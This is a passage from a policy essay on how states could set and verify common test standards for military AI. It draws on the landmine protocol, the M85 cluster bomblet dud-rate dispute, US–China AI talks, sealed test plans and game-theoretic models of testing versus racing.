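A confidence-building measure is a step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other, usually without limiting their weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021). States could publicly stress that testing matters, tell one another about their test procedures and work towards common standards. These steps don't require a treaty, and a state could begin alone.

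Sharing advice on testing could improve a rival's weapons. For example, a drone that no longer attacks pipe lorries by mistake has more ammunition left for tanks. But two countries at peace both suffer if a patrol drone fires by accident, and general advice about procedures reveals much less than a list of known faults. Sharing is therefore easier to justify when it helps prevent accidents that could start a war than when it helps fix weaknesses that matter only once a war has begun.

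The former official told DefenseScoop that a country can't prove that a killing like the one involving the fictional pilot in the Track 2 exercise was an accident unless it has already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. This is true if the work leaves evidence that others can examine, but good test results alone can make a claim of accident harder to believe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbour puts the chance of a deliberate attack on one of its aircraft this year at *a* and the chance of a malfunction with the same result at *m*. If an aircraft is shot down, the neighbour should believe it was an accident with probability

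m / (m + a)

Suppose a neighbouring country puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a malfunction causing a shooting at 4 in 1,000. If a shooting happens, the neighbour should think it 80% likely to be a malfunction. If new tests convince the neighbour that the chance of a malfunction is only 1 in 10,000, that figure falls to 9%. Better testing therefore makes a shooting much less likely, but it also makes a claim of malfunction less believable if one happens. The country responsible would then need evidence about that shooting, such as records of what the weapon detected and a fault that testers could reproduce. This is a good reason for the model practices to treat investigation as part of testing.

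Brazil proposed starting with a common vocabulary. Its 2025 paper for the CCW talks, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, concerns an ontological standard from IEEE, the international engineers' association. The paper's title describes the standard as a possible "building block" for confidence-building measures and for developing and using autonomous weapons. An ontology defines terms and their relationships precisely enough for engineers and software to use them consistently. The standard does not provide a test method or a pass mark for a weapon, but it could prevent misunderstandings like the one over "system" and "platform", and might have helped in the Geneva dispute over "predictability".

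Davidovic and Regan's account of just preparation for war offers a moral argument for testing that doesn't depend on reassuring anyone. On this view, states have a duty to test carefully before a war begins. A country that might one day use the drone near a town must find out in peacetime whether it can tell buses from tanks, since there may be no time to do so later. The duty holds even if rivals test nothing, so a prisoner's dilemma would not excuse a state from testing. The duty does not specify how much testing is enough, and governments that accept it could still disagree about whether to require 11 flights or 299.

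### Allies that already share test ranges

Armed forces have long tested weapons on one another's ranges. The United States does so through the International Test and Evaluation Program, which began with a 2001 law. DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)* lists 12 bilateral and two multilateral memorandums, and 33 project agreements in effect during fiscal year 2024. Partners can use each other's facilities, lend equipment, exchange data and run joint trials.

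Most of the projects have nothing to do with AI. Germany tested a new assault rifle in desert, cold and tropical conditions at American ranges, and the US Army works with Britain on protective suits, using a moving mannequin exposed to real chemical agents. Only three of the 33 agreements explicitly concern autonomous vehicles. Two are with Germany, one for lending American measuring equipment to a robotics centre in Koblenz and one for a working group on test instruments that runs until 2028. The third, with Italy, is for a working group that is due to run until 2030 and exchanges test procedures for unmanned vehicles, including "weaponized autonomous platforms".

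The rifle trials suggest how such agreements could help with learned models. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, argues that tests in more varied surroundings can make AI more robust, and that good performance in an unfamiliar place can reassure allies. Returning to an earlier example, suppose that the drone has flown 299 times without a failure at home, in conditions that cover 90% of its wartime missions, which supports an overall failure rate of at most 10.9%. Now suppose that four-fifths of the missions left out would be in snow, and an ally lends the army a snowy range. Another 59 flights there without a failure would support a failure rate in snow of at most 5%. The upper limit on the overall rate becomes

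0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 100% = 3.3%

The confidence in this limit is at least 90% rather than 95%, because the limit combines two separate estimates. Even so, the 59 flights in the ally's snow provide evidence that no number of flights at home could provide.

Stanley-Lockman considers purpose-built joint test sites perhaps the best technical solution but doubts that governments would quickly agree on funding. She suggests testing as a service, in which one country pays another for each use of its facilities, as existing agreements already allow. Europe alone has more than 100 defence test facilities. Paying per use could help countries that can't afford their own, and working groups could use the same agreements to draft common standards for testing AI. She also found that countries in Asia and the Pacific were under-represented in the existing arrangements. Japan has since signed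 a memorandum on test cooperation that runs from March 2024 to 2049.

The arrangements have limits. Lending a test range to an ally does not commit the host to accepting the ally's results, and the German and Italian working groups exchange procedures and data rather than certificates. Useful tests of a learned model may also require images or software that its owner will not show anyone, and Stanley-Lockman acknowledges that data exchange is sensitive even between friendly states. DOT&E, which runs the programme, also had its staff cut by about half in 2025.

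An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Washington to share AI models with its allies, write common technical standards and jointly adopt the best test practices. Forces that expect to fight together have a practical reason to do this, since a software error in an American air-defence battery can kill a British pilot. But states that want a common approach may still fail to agree on one, as NATO's attempt at a certification standard shows.

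Agreements among allies also do little about a rival's weapons, and Stanley-Lockman presents them partly as a way to compete with China and Russia. They could produce a standard that other countries later adopt, but rivals would find it harder to accept a method that an alliance developed to beat them than one they had helped to write.

### The American and Chinese governments

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The current talks began in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two delegations. After a summit at the White House later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow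 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and Beijing called it AI.

The US and Chinese governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He and other experts mostly had civilian systems in mind, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers or accidentally shuts down a hospital. Another of these experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected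 nuclear command.

A threshold for reporting military incidents would be harder to set. If every false radar alarm counted, officers would send so many messages that a serious one might go unnoticed, and they would also reveal how often their software fails. If only deaths counted, nobody would report near misses, even though those reports might help prevent deaths. The model practices suggest agreeing in advance on the type and severity of incidents to report, which would give the two governments a starting point.

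Testing civilian models is on the agenda, at least for the American side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He did not mention tests of military systems. Civilian and military testing overlap, since the Pentagon now runs commercial models on its classified networks. But an agent that plans air strikes has tools, data and instructions that its underlying model did not have when the supplier tested it.

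Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent gave two versions of the agreement, one that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The second is much weaker, since it could allow a general to order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

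VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting included the agreement. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but did not mention weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

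Testing is just as necessary when humans are involved, as the Patriot shootings showed. If the two governments want their agreement to have a practical effect, they could start by testing how many bad recommendations their own officers catch. Each could do this privately and tell the other only how it ran the test.

Officials scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, again within the trade negotiations, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue to open"). Trade officials are an odd choice to discuss weapons tests, but they meet regularly and have the attention of both leaders, which the Track 2 experts never had.

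### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Participants | What it contains on testing | Legal force | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model practices, 2024 | American, Chinese, Indian and European experts | 22 practices, from design to accident investigation | None | No known government adoption |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | States that endorse it | Rigorous tests within defined uses, over a system's whole life | None | 58 states by November 2024; current US commitment unclear |
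| REAIM texts, 2023 to 2026 | States attending the summits | Further discussion of test protocols (Seoul) | None | About 60 states, then about 60, then 35 |
| General Assembly resolutions | All UN members | No test requirements | Recommendations only | 159 votes for the first; informal talks in June 2026 |
| Horowitz and Scharre's measures, 2021 | Any states, including rivals | Openness about procedures, common standards | None | Partly reflected in later voluntary texts |
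| Brazil's paper, 2025 | Proposed to the parties to the CCW | A shared vocabulary | None | Not in the 2026 report |
| International Test and Evaluation Program | The United States and its partners | Shared ranges, equipment and data | Agreements between defence ministries | 33 projects in fiscal year 2024, three explicitly on autonomous vehicles |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | The two governments | Exchange on tests of advanced models, expected by the United States | None announced | First round held in September 2026 |

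The American test programme with allies is the only entry in the table that has paid for trials or moved equipment between countries. Each of its projects gives both armies something they want soon, such as a cold-weather test range or a set of instruments. The other proposals mostly ask a government to restrain itself or reveal something in return for safer behaviour by others that it may be unable to confirm.

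## How a common test standard could be set and checked

States that want a common test standard for military AI have to agree on a rule and then find a way to check whether others follow it. States have tried to do both for older weapons, with mixed results.

### The failure limits in the mines protocol

The CCW already has a protocol that limits failure rates. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, which states agreed in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Each mine must have a device that blows it up after a time and a back-up that shuts it down, for example by letting a battery run flat. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. So if 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of those.

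Testers could check these limits easily, because a mine either still works or does not. An army could lay mines with live fuzes but no explosive and check them four months later. By the formula for trials without a failure, the test would support the 10% limit if 29 mines all self-destructed on time. Supporting the limit of one in 1,000 would take 2,995 mines that had all stopped working.

Yet the protocol doesn't require anyone to do this. Its technical annex has no test method or sample size, and its compliance article gives nobody a right to inspect. The parties hold a yearly conference and file national reports, due by 31 March according to UNODA's *State submissions of Amended Protocol II national annual reports*. If one party doubts another's compliance, the two must consult. The limits also apply to how the mines are "designed and constructed", so a state whose mines failed more often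 in a flooded field could reply that the design was sound.

States could wait up to nine years after the protocol took effect to apply the limits to mines they had already made. Belarus used that clause in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Later talks on anti-vehicle mines produced no new protocol. In a 2006 paper on UNODA's website, the coordinator of those talks named "detectability" and "active life" as the most controversial issues. The 1996 text is good evidence that a body working by consensus can agree on a failure rate when failure is a simple event, but it is no evidence that the mines comply.

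### The M85, in tests and in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet weighing 292 grams. The usual artillery shell carries 49 of them, opens a few hundred metres above the ground and scatters them over the target. If a bomblet fails to explode on impact, a self-destruct device is meant to set it off soon afterwards. If that also fails, the bomblet is a dud and can kill anyone who picks it up years later.

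The manufacturer claimed a dud rate below 1%, Ynetnews reported. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity, many countries, including Norway, bought such bomblets because tests showed a dud rate of about 1%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the test results with what deminers found after two wars.

| Where the figure comes from | Share of duds |
|---|---|
| British planning assumption for Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
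| Norwegian tests, 2006, average | 1.11% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006, strongest charge fired | 1.47% |
| Recollection of a bomb disposal expert, Iraq, 2003 | 4% to 8% |
| Three sites in southern Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

British guns fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq. A failure rate of 0.74% would have left about 760 duds, while the rate the expert remembered, two to four per shell, would have left between 4,000 and 8,000.

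Israel had not released the locations of its strikes in Lebanon or the number of shells it fired, so the researchers estimated dud rates from the traces of each strike and the duds that deminers found on and below the surface. At one site where they could not calculate a rate, 20 duds lay in a 50-by-50-metre square. With a dud rate of 1%, about 40 shells would have had to hit that square, and they would have left obvious traces.

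The figures for Lebanon come from only three sites, and sites were put on the deminers' list because somebody had found duds there, so the figures leave out places where every bomblet exploded. At another site, a clearance group estimated 1.5% to 3% after a brief visit, though it expected a full search to find more. Human Rights Watch noted that Israel had also made an older version without the self-destruct device, and duds of that type could have inflated the count. But the researchers photographed the bomblets to keep the two types apart, and they left out shells that had failed to open properly, since including them would have raised the rates. They did not claim to have found an average for the whole war, but rates of around 10% at three sites are very hard to reconcile with the manufacturer's 1%.

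The problem was the test conditions, so a larger test would not have closed the gap. The published figures imply that Norway tested roughly 9,600 bomblets, enough to estimate the dud rate on that range to within about 0.2 percentage points. The range had hard ground, which helps a bomblet explode on impact, so the self-destruct device was rarely needed and prevented only 26 duds. Testers stopped for a day in high wind because the noise disturbed the microphones that counted the explosions. In 1999 Norwegian testers had planted spruce trees on the range and no bomblets caught in them, but in Lebanon many caught in olive trees. Stronger propellant charges also spin the bomblets faster and break more of them, and the Norwegian guns could not fire the strongest charge that British and Israeli guns can.

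### What has to accompany a number

The M85 dispute also showed how much a failure rate depends on how it is defined. The British defence ministry combined a 2.3% failure rate from a trial with a 0.74% rate from a batch of acceptance tests and reported 1.9%. A treaty limit would have to specify whether a weapon must pass on average or under the worst test conditions.

In 2007 Germany proposed a limit of 1% on "dangerous" duds, meaning bomblets that failed to explode and had an armed fuze. King and colleagues give an example in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The dud rate is 7%, but the "dangerous" dud rate is only 0.7%, so the weapon meets the limit. But when Norwegian researchers tumbled 133 unarmed duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, 32 exploded. An army could lower a drone's reported failure rate in the same way, by counting a wrong attack as a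 failure only if someone died.

A low failure rate can also leave many duds. The UN-backed clearance centre in Lebanon estimated that about four million bomblets of all types were used there. Even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* cites clearance experts' estimate that many of the types used failed about 25% of the time.

King and colleagues concluded that a treaty based on a failure rate would need elaborate test criteria, openness about results and unusually comprehensive monitoring, which few states would accept. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans most cluster weapons outright. It exempts a few based on features that anyone can check, such as the number and weight of the bomblets, rather than on a failure rate. Lithuania has since withdrawn from the convention. Its notice of withdrawal prompted Norwegian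 People's Aid to reissue the study in September 2025 to counter new claims that self-destruct devices make such weapons safe.

The Lebanon study shows that outsiders can check a manufacturer's claim about a weapon without help from the army that used it. This was possible because a dud stays where it fell and its type is visible. But a burnt lorry does not show whether a network or an operator chose it as the target, so checks on AI in the field would depend much more on the army's own records.

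### How aviation and munitions safety share results

Civil aviation has long relied on mutual recognition, by which one state accepts another's test results or certificates. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the issuing state's rules meet common minimum standards. For new designs, the American and European regulators have agreed to rely on much of each other's work, and they inspect each other's methods to check that they can still do so.

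Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, damaged other regulators' trust in American certification. They killed 346 people, and it emerged that the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The European regulator insisted on its own review, which it could do because Boeing wanted to sell aircraft in Europe, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the Americans. A country buying drones has similar leverage over the seller, but not over a rival whose drones it fears.

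NATO members use the same tests to check whether ammunition will explode by accident. Testers put a munition in a fuel fire, heat it slowly, shoot at it and set off another one beside it, then grade the reaction on a scale from detonation to no reaction. In the fuel fire, the munition should do nothing worse than burn. Each country still decides for itself what to accept, but a navy that stores an ally's missiles next to its own has a strong reason to want the results.

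These results are easy to share because they reveal almost nothing about how a weapon performs in combat. Knowing that a missile burns in a fire without exploding does not help an enemy shoot it down. Test results for an image recogniser are harder to share, because a list of the pictures that fool it would help an enemy directly.

### Six kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What a state must reveal | What another state learns |
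|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Nothing about its weapons | What the state means by words such as "failure" |
| Common process | Its procedures and who approves them | Which steps should happen, but not how they turned out |
| Common scenarios | That it ran them, and perhaps its scores | How the system did in those conditions |
| Mutual recognition | Its methods and selected results | Whether it can skip tests of its own |
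| Joint test ranges | The working system, seen from outside | How the system behaved on the days of the trial |
| Third-party certification | The system and its test data, to the certifier | The verdict of somebody with no stake in it |

The table lists the agreements roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger agreement doesn't always reveal more to a rival. For example, a certifier might have full access to a system but publish only whether it passed.

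Agreeing on a shared vocabulary takes little effort and makes the other agreements possible. Without one, two armies could promise the same failure rate but calculate it differently, as with the two rates for the Patriot shootings.

Under a common process, states would agree on steps such as independent review and retesting after each change to the network. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, suggest publishing the process but not the details of particular systems. The United States already does this with its legal reviews. If a state published its process, other states could ask why a step was missing, but they would have to take its word that it had carried out the listed steps.

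Common scenarios would let states compare results. But if developers knew the scenarios in advance, they could train their networks to pass only those. States could instead agree on a set of, say, 1,000 scenarios and draw 59 at random once the developers had frozen the software. A drone that fails in 50 of the 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59. This test would predict performance in war only if the 1,000 scenarios resembled wartime conditions. Tests of the M85 submunition, for example, did not include the olive trees found where it was later used.

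Mutual recognition requires each state to trust the other's testers as well as its weapons. Stanley-Lockman describes two existing tools that could help allies build that trust. The United States has quality-assurance agreements with six countries, including South Korea and Poland. Its wider procurement agreements can include annexes that list exactly which technical data may be exchanged, so the partners can withhold the most sensitive items. Each certificate would still have to state the operating conditions it covers, because a Finnish certificate for flights over snow would be of little use to a buyer in a desert.

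Visitors to a joint test range can check whether a drone ignores a bus without seeing the drone's software. The standard American project template allows multiple test periods over several years, which suits systems that their makers retrain. But visitors cannot easily tell whether the drone on the range runs the same neural network as the drones in the depot.

Third-party certification would give the most trustworthy result if the certifier were competent and independent. But it is also the option armed forces are least likely to accept, because they would have to give the certifier a working copy of the weapon.

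### Detailed results expose weak points

Secrecy is probably the largest obstacle to rivals setting and checking a common test standard. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control usually fails because monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that the state complies, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that information gathered to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

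Suppose an army announces that its drone labels 95% of vehicles correctly. This would help an enemy little, but it would also do little to reassure a neighbouring country, because the army may have tested only in clear air. The neighbour asks for results by condition, and the army reports 98% in clear air, 90% in dust and 60% in smoke. These results are far more convincing, because an army inventing its results would be unlikely to include a score as low as 60%. However, an enemy who saw them would learn to use smoke against the drone.

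For some weapons, states can agree on a level of detail that satisfies one side without endangering the other. An inspector can count missile silos without learning how to defeat the missiles. Such a level is harder to find for learned models, and may not exist. Regan and Davidovic point out that nobody can see from the outside whether a weapon uses AI, and that any assessment may soon be out of date. Inspectors would therefore have to do more than count weapons, and states would have to repeat the inspections.

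States could share only their tests of what a drone must not attack. Results on school buses, ambulances and passing airliners matter most to neighbours and reveal less about how well the drone finds tanks. Sharing them still carries a risk, because an enemy that knows the drone never attacks ambulances may start moving shells in them. That would be a war crime, but some armies would risk it. A state could reduce the danger by publishing a pass mark for such objects without explaining how the network recognises them.

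Stanley-Lockman notes that even allies may hesitate to share test data that would reveal their systems' vulnerabilities. Companies often own the data, so two governments may be unable to exchange it even if both are willing.

States defended this secrecy during the Geneva talks. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and taking into account national security and commercial restrictions. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate asked the chair to record a further limit. According to the UN's automatic transcript, she said nobody should read the report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets".

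Türkiye exports armed drones, so it has commercial as well as military reasons for the statement. The limit would harm a test standard less than it might seem. A neighbour could learn little from source code alone about what a network will attack. It could learn more from the training data, by checking whether they included any snow. Türkiye did not mention test results, which a common standard would mostly need.

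Politics may matter as much as technology in setting a common standard. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic change, such as a new leader, can create uncertainty that makes agreements between adversaries possible. If she is right, it would be sensible to work out how to share tests before governments are ready to do so.

### Sealed plans, neutral laboratories and incident reports

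A state can commit to a test plan without showing it to anyone. Before the trials, its officials write down the conditions, the number of flights and the definition of failure, then add a long random number. They run all of this through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint:

fingerprint = H( plan, random number )

The officials give the fingerprint to the other state. Nobody can work back from it to the plan, and the random number stops the other state from testing guesses. If the officials later reveal the plan, for instance after an accident, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that they have not changed the plan, such as by lowering the pass mark after poor results or extending the campaign after a failure.

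A sealed plan does not prove that the trials took place. The state could also seal the record of each flight and let its rival choose some to open. If it seals 300 records, 30 of them false, and the rival picks 30 at random, the chance that the rival picks no false ones is about 3.6%. But the rival must be able to recognise a false record, and each genuine record it opens reveals to the rival how the drone behaved in one set of conditions. States would also have to limit themselves to one sealed plan per system, because an army could otherwise seal twenty and later open only the one that made its system look best.

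A neutral laboratory could run the tests and publish only whether the system passed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons uses a network of national laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests, and it sends samples to more than one of them. A similar network for AI could test its laboratories by hiding known faults in sample models and seeing which laboratories found them. However, chemists can analyse a sample without gaining a weapon, while an AI laboratory would hold copies of several armies' target-recognition systems, making it a prime target for spies.

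Some techniques could reduce that danger. Stanley-Lockman describes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. In principle, a laboratory could run an encrypted network on its own secret pictures without either side seeing the other's material. This method is still far slower than ordinary computing for large image networks. It would also test only the network, not the camera, the airframe or the crew.

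Incident reports provide evidence from actual use, which laboratory tests cannot. The model practices already propose standards for investigating serious incidents. But the number of incidents an army reports depends on its honesty as well as its safety. If one army has ten wrongful attacks and reports eight, while another has forty and reports two, the second will appear four times safer. Outside evidence can partly correct this, as the deminers' work did in Lebanon, so states would help one another by giving investigators access to the site and preserving the weapon's records.

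Sealed plans look like the best remedy to start with. They are cheap, they reveal nothing unless a state chooses to open them, and two rivals could try them without trusting a third party.

### When testing pays and when racing defeats it

Regan and Davidovic worry that a security dilemma can outweigh an army's own reasons to test. If states believe that weapons operating at machine speed give a decisive advantage, each may rush to field them before its rivals do.

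A change to the earlier table of invented payoffs can show how. There, an army that skipped its tests lost *c* points through failures, and if it alone skipped them, it gained 3 points and its slower rival lost 3. Call that gain *g* and that loss *l*. Keep *c* at 5 and *g* at 3, but suppose that being slower is much more dangerous, so that *l* is 8. The first army's payoffs become:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
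|---|---|---|
| Army tests | 10 | 2 |
| Army skips the tests | 8 | 5 |

If the army knows that its rival tests, it should test too, because 10 beats 8. If it knows that its rival does not, it should skip the tests, because 5 beats 2. Both armies would prefer to end up with 10, but an army that doubts its rival may settle for 5. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the rival testing. Testing is the better choice if

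10q + 2(1 − q) ≥ 8q + 5(1 − q)

which holds when *q* is at least 60%. In general, whenever *c* lies between *g* and *l*, the army should test if

q ≥ (l − c) / (l − g)

In this situation a common standard can change what armies do just by providing information, even if it doesn't prove that the rival tests. If sealed plans and a few joint trials raise *q* from 50% to 70%, both armies will test. An army that takes its own failures more seriously needs less reassurance, so if *c* rises to 7, the threshold falls to 20%.

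Now suppose a war seems close, and the gain from being first rises to 6 while *c* is still 5. If the rival tests, skipping the tests is now worth 11, while testing is worth 10. Skipping is still better if the rival skips too. Perfect information about the rival no longer helps, because each army would skip its tests even if it were certain that the other was testing.

Only the consequences of cheating can then keep armies to the agreement. An army that cheats gains one point this year. If the rival finds out and skips its own tests next year, both get 5 points instead of 10, so the cheat loses 5. On average, cheating therefore loses points if the chance of detection is above 20%, which even modest monitoring might achieve. But this calculation assumes that an army values next year's points as much as this year's. An army that expects to fight in the spring will give next year's tests little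 weight, so states would do best to start testing, and set up the means of checking it, when war seems unlikely.

No government could put real numbers into these tables, and governments do not act as single decision-makers. A ministry may want tests that a manufacturer would rather avoid. The model is useful mainly for showing that doubt about a rival and eagerness to be first are different problems, and that a test standard addresses doubt much better than eagerness.

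### Would a certificate legitimise autonomous weapons?

Campaigners may object that a test standard would make autonomous weapons respectable. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for binding prohibitions and controls before such weapons "become entrenched in military practice". A certificate could help entrench them, because manufacturers could advertise it and ministers could use it to deflect criticism.

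The M85 case supports this objection. King and colleagues feared that a failure limit would legitimise a problematic class of weapons and so increase their use. They also cite an earlier finding by Human Rights Watch that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care. If testing halved the rate of wrong attacks by drones, but commanders launched three times as many drones because they were certified, the number of wrong attacks would rise by half.

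For landmines, however, setting technical limits did not prevent a ban. A year after the CCW set its limits for self-destructing mines, states that found those limits too weak concluded a separate treaty banning all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but they are parties to the CCW protocol, so its limits still bind them. A test standard for autonomous weapons could similarly set a minimum for states that would refuse a ban.

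The campaigners would be right to distrust a certificate that calls a drone "safe". A record that the drone made no wrong attacks in 598 flights over dry farmland in daylight would be harder to misuse, because a court or a journalist could see from it that the army had no test evidence for flights over a town at night. The experts who are to work out a CCW instrument by 2028 could require such records and also ban weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, since an army would need test evidence to show that its weapon was not covered by the ban.

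### Would it favour rich states?

Testing has large fixed costs. Suppose a campaign of 299 flights costs $20,000 a flight, or about $6 million. This would add roughly $600 to the price of each drone if the manufacturer sells 10,000, but $60,000 if it sells 100. A strict standard could therefore drive small manufacturers out of the market. States with large test ranges would also have the most influence over the test scenarios, and might choose ones that their own weapons already pass.

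Without a standard, poorer states still have to rely on the seller's figures, as the buyers of the M85 did. If exporters had to hand over their test plans and results, a buyer could see that nobody had flown the drone in heavy rain and spend its limited budget on testing that. Neighbouring countries with similar terrain could share the cost.

Rich states might write the test scenarios to suit themselves, and this risk is harder to remove. Giving every party the right to add its own scenarios would help. A country with narrow streets, monsoon rain and brightly painted lorries could then include all of these in the tests for a drone that its makers had tested only over dry farmland.
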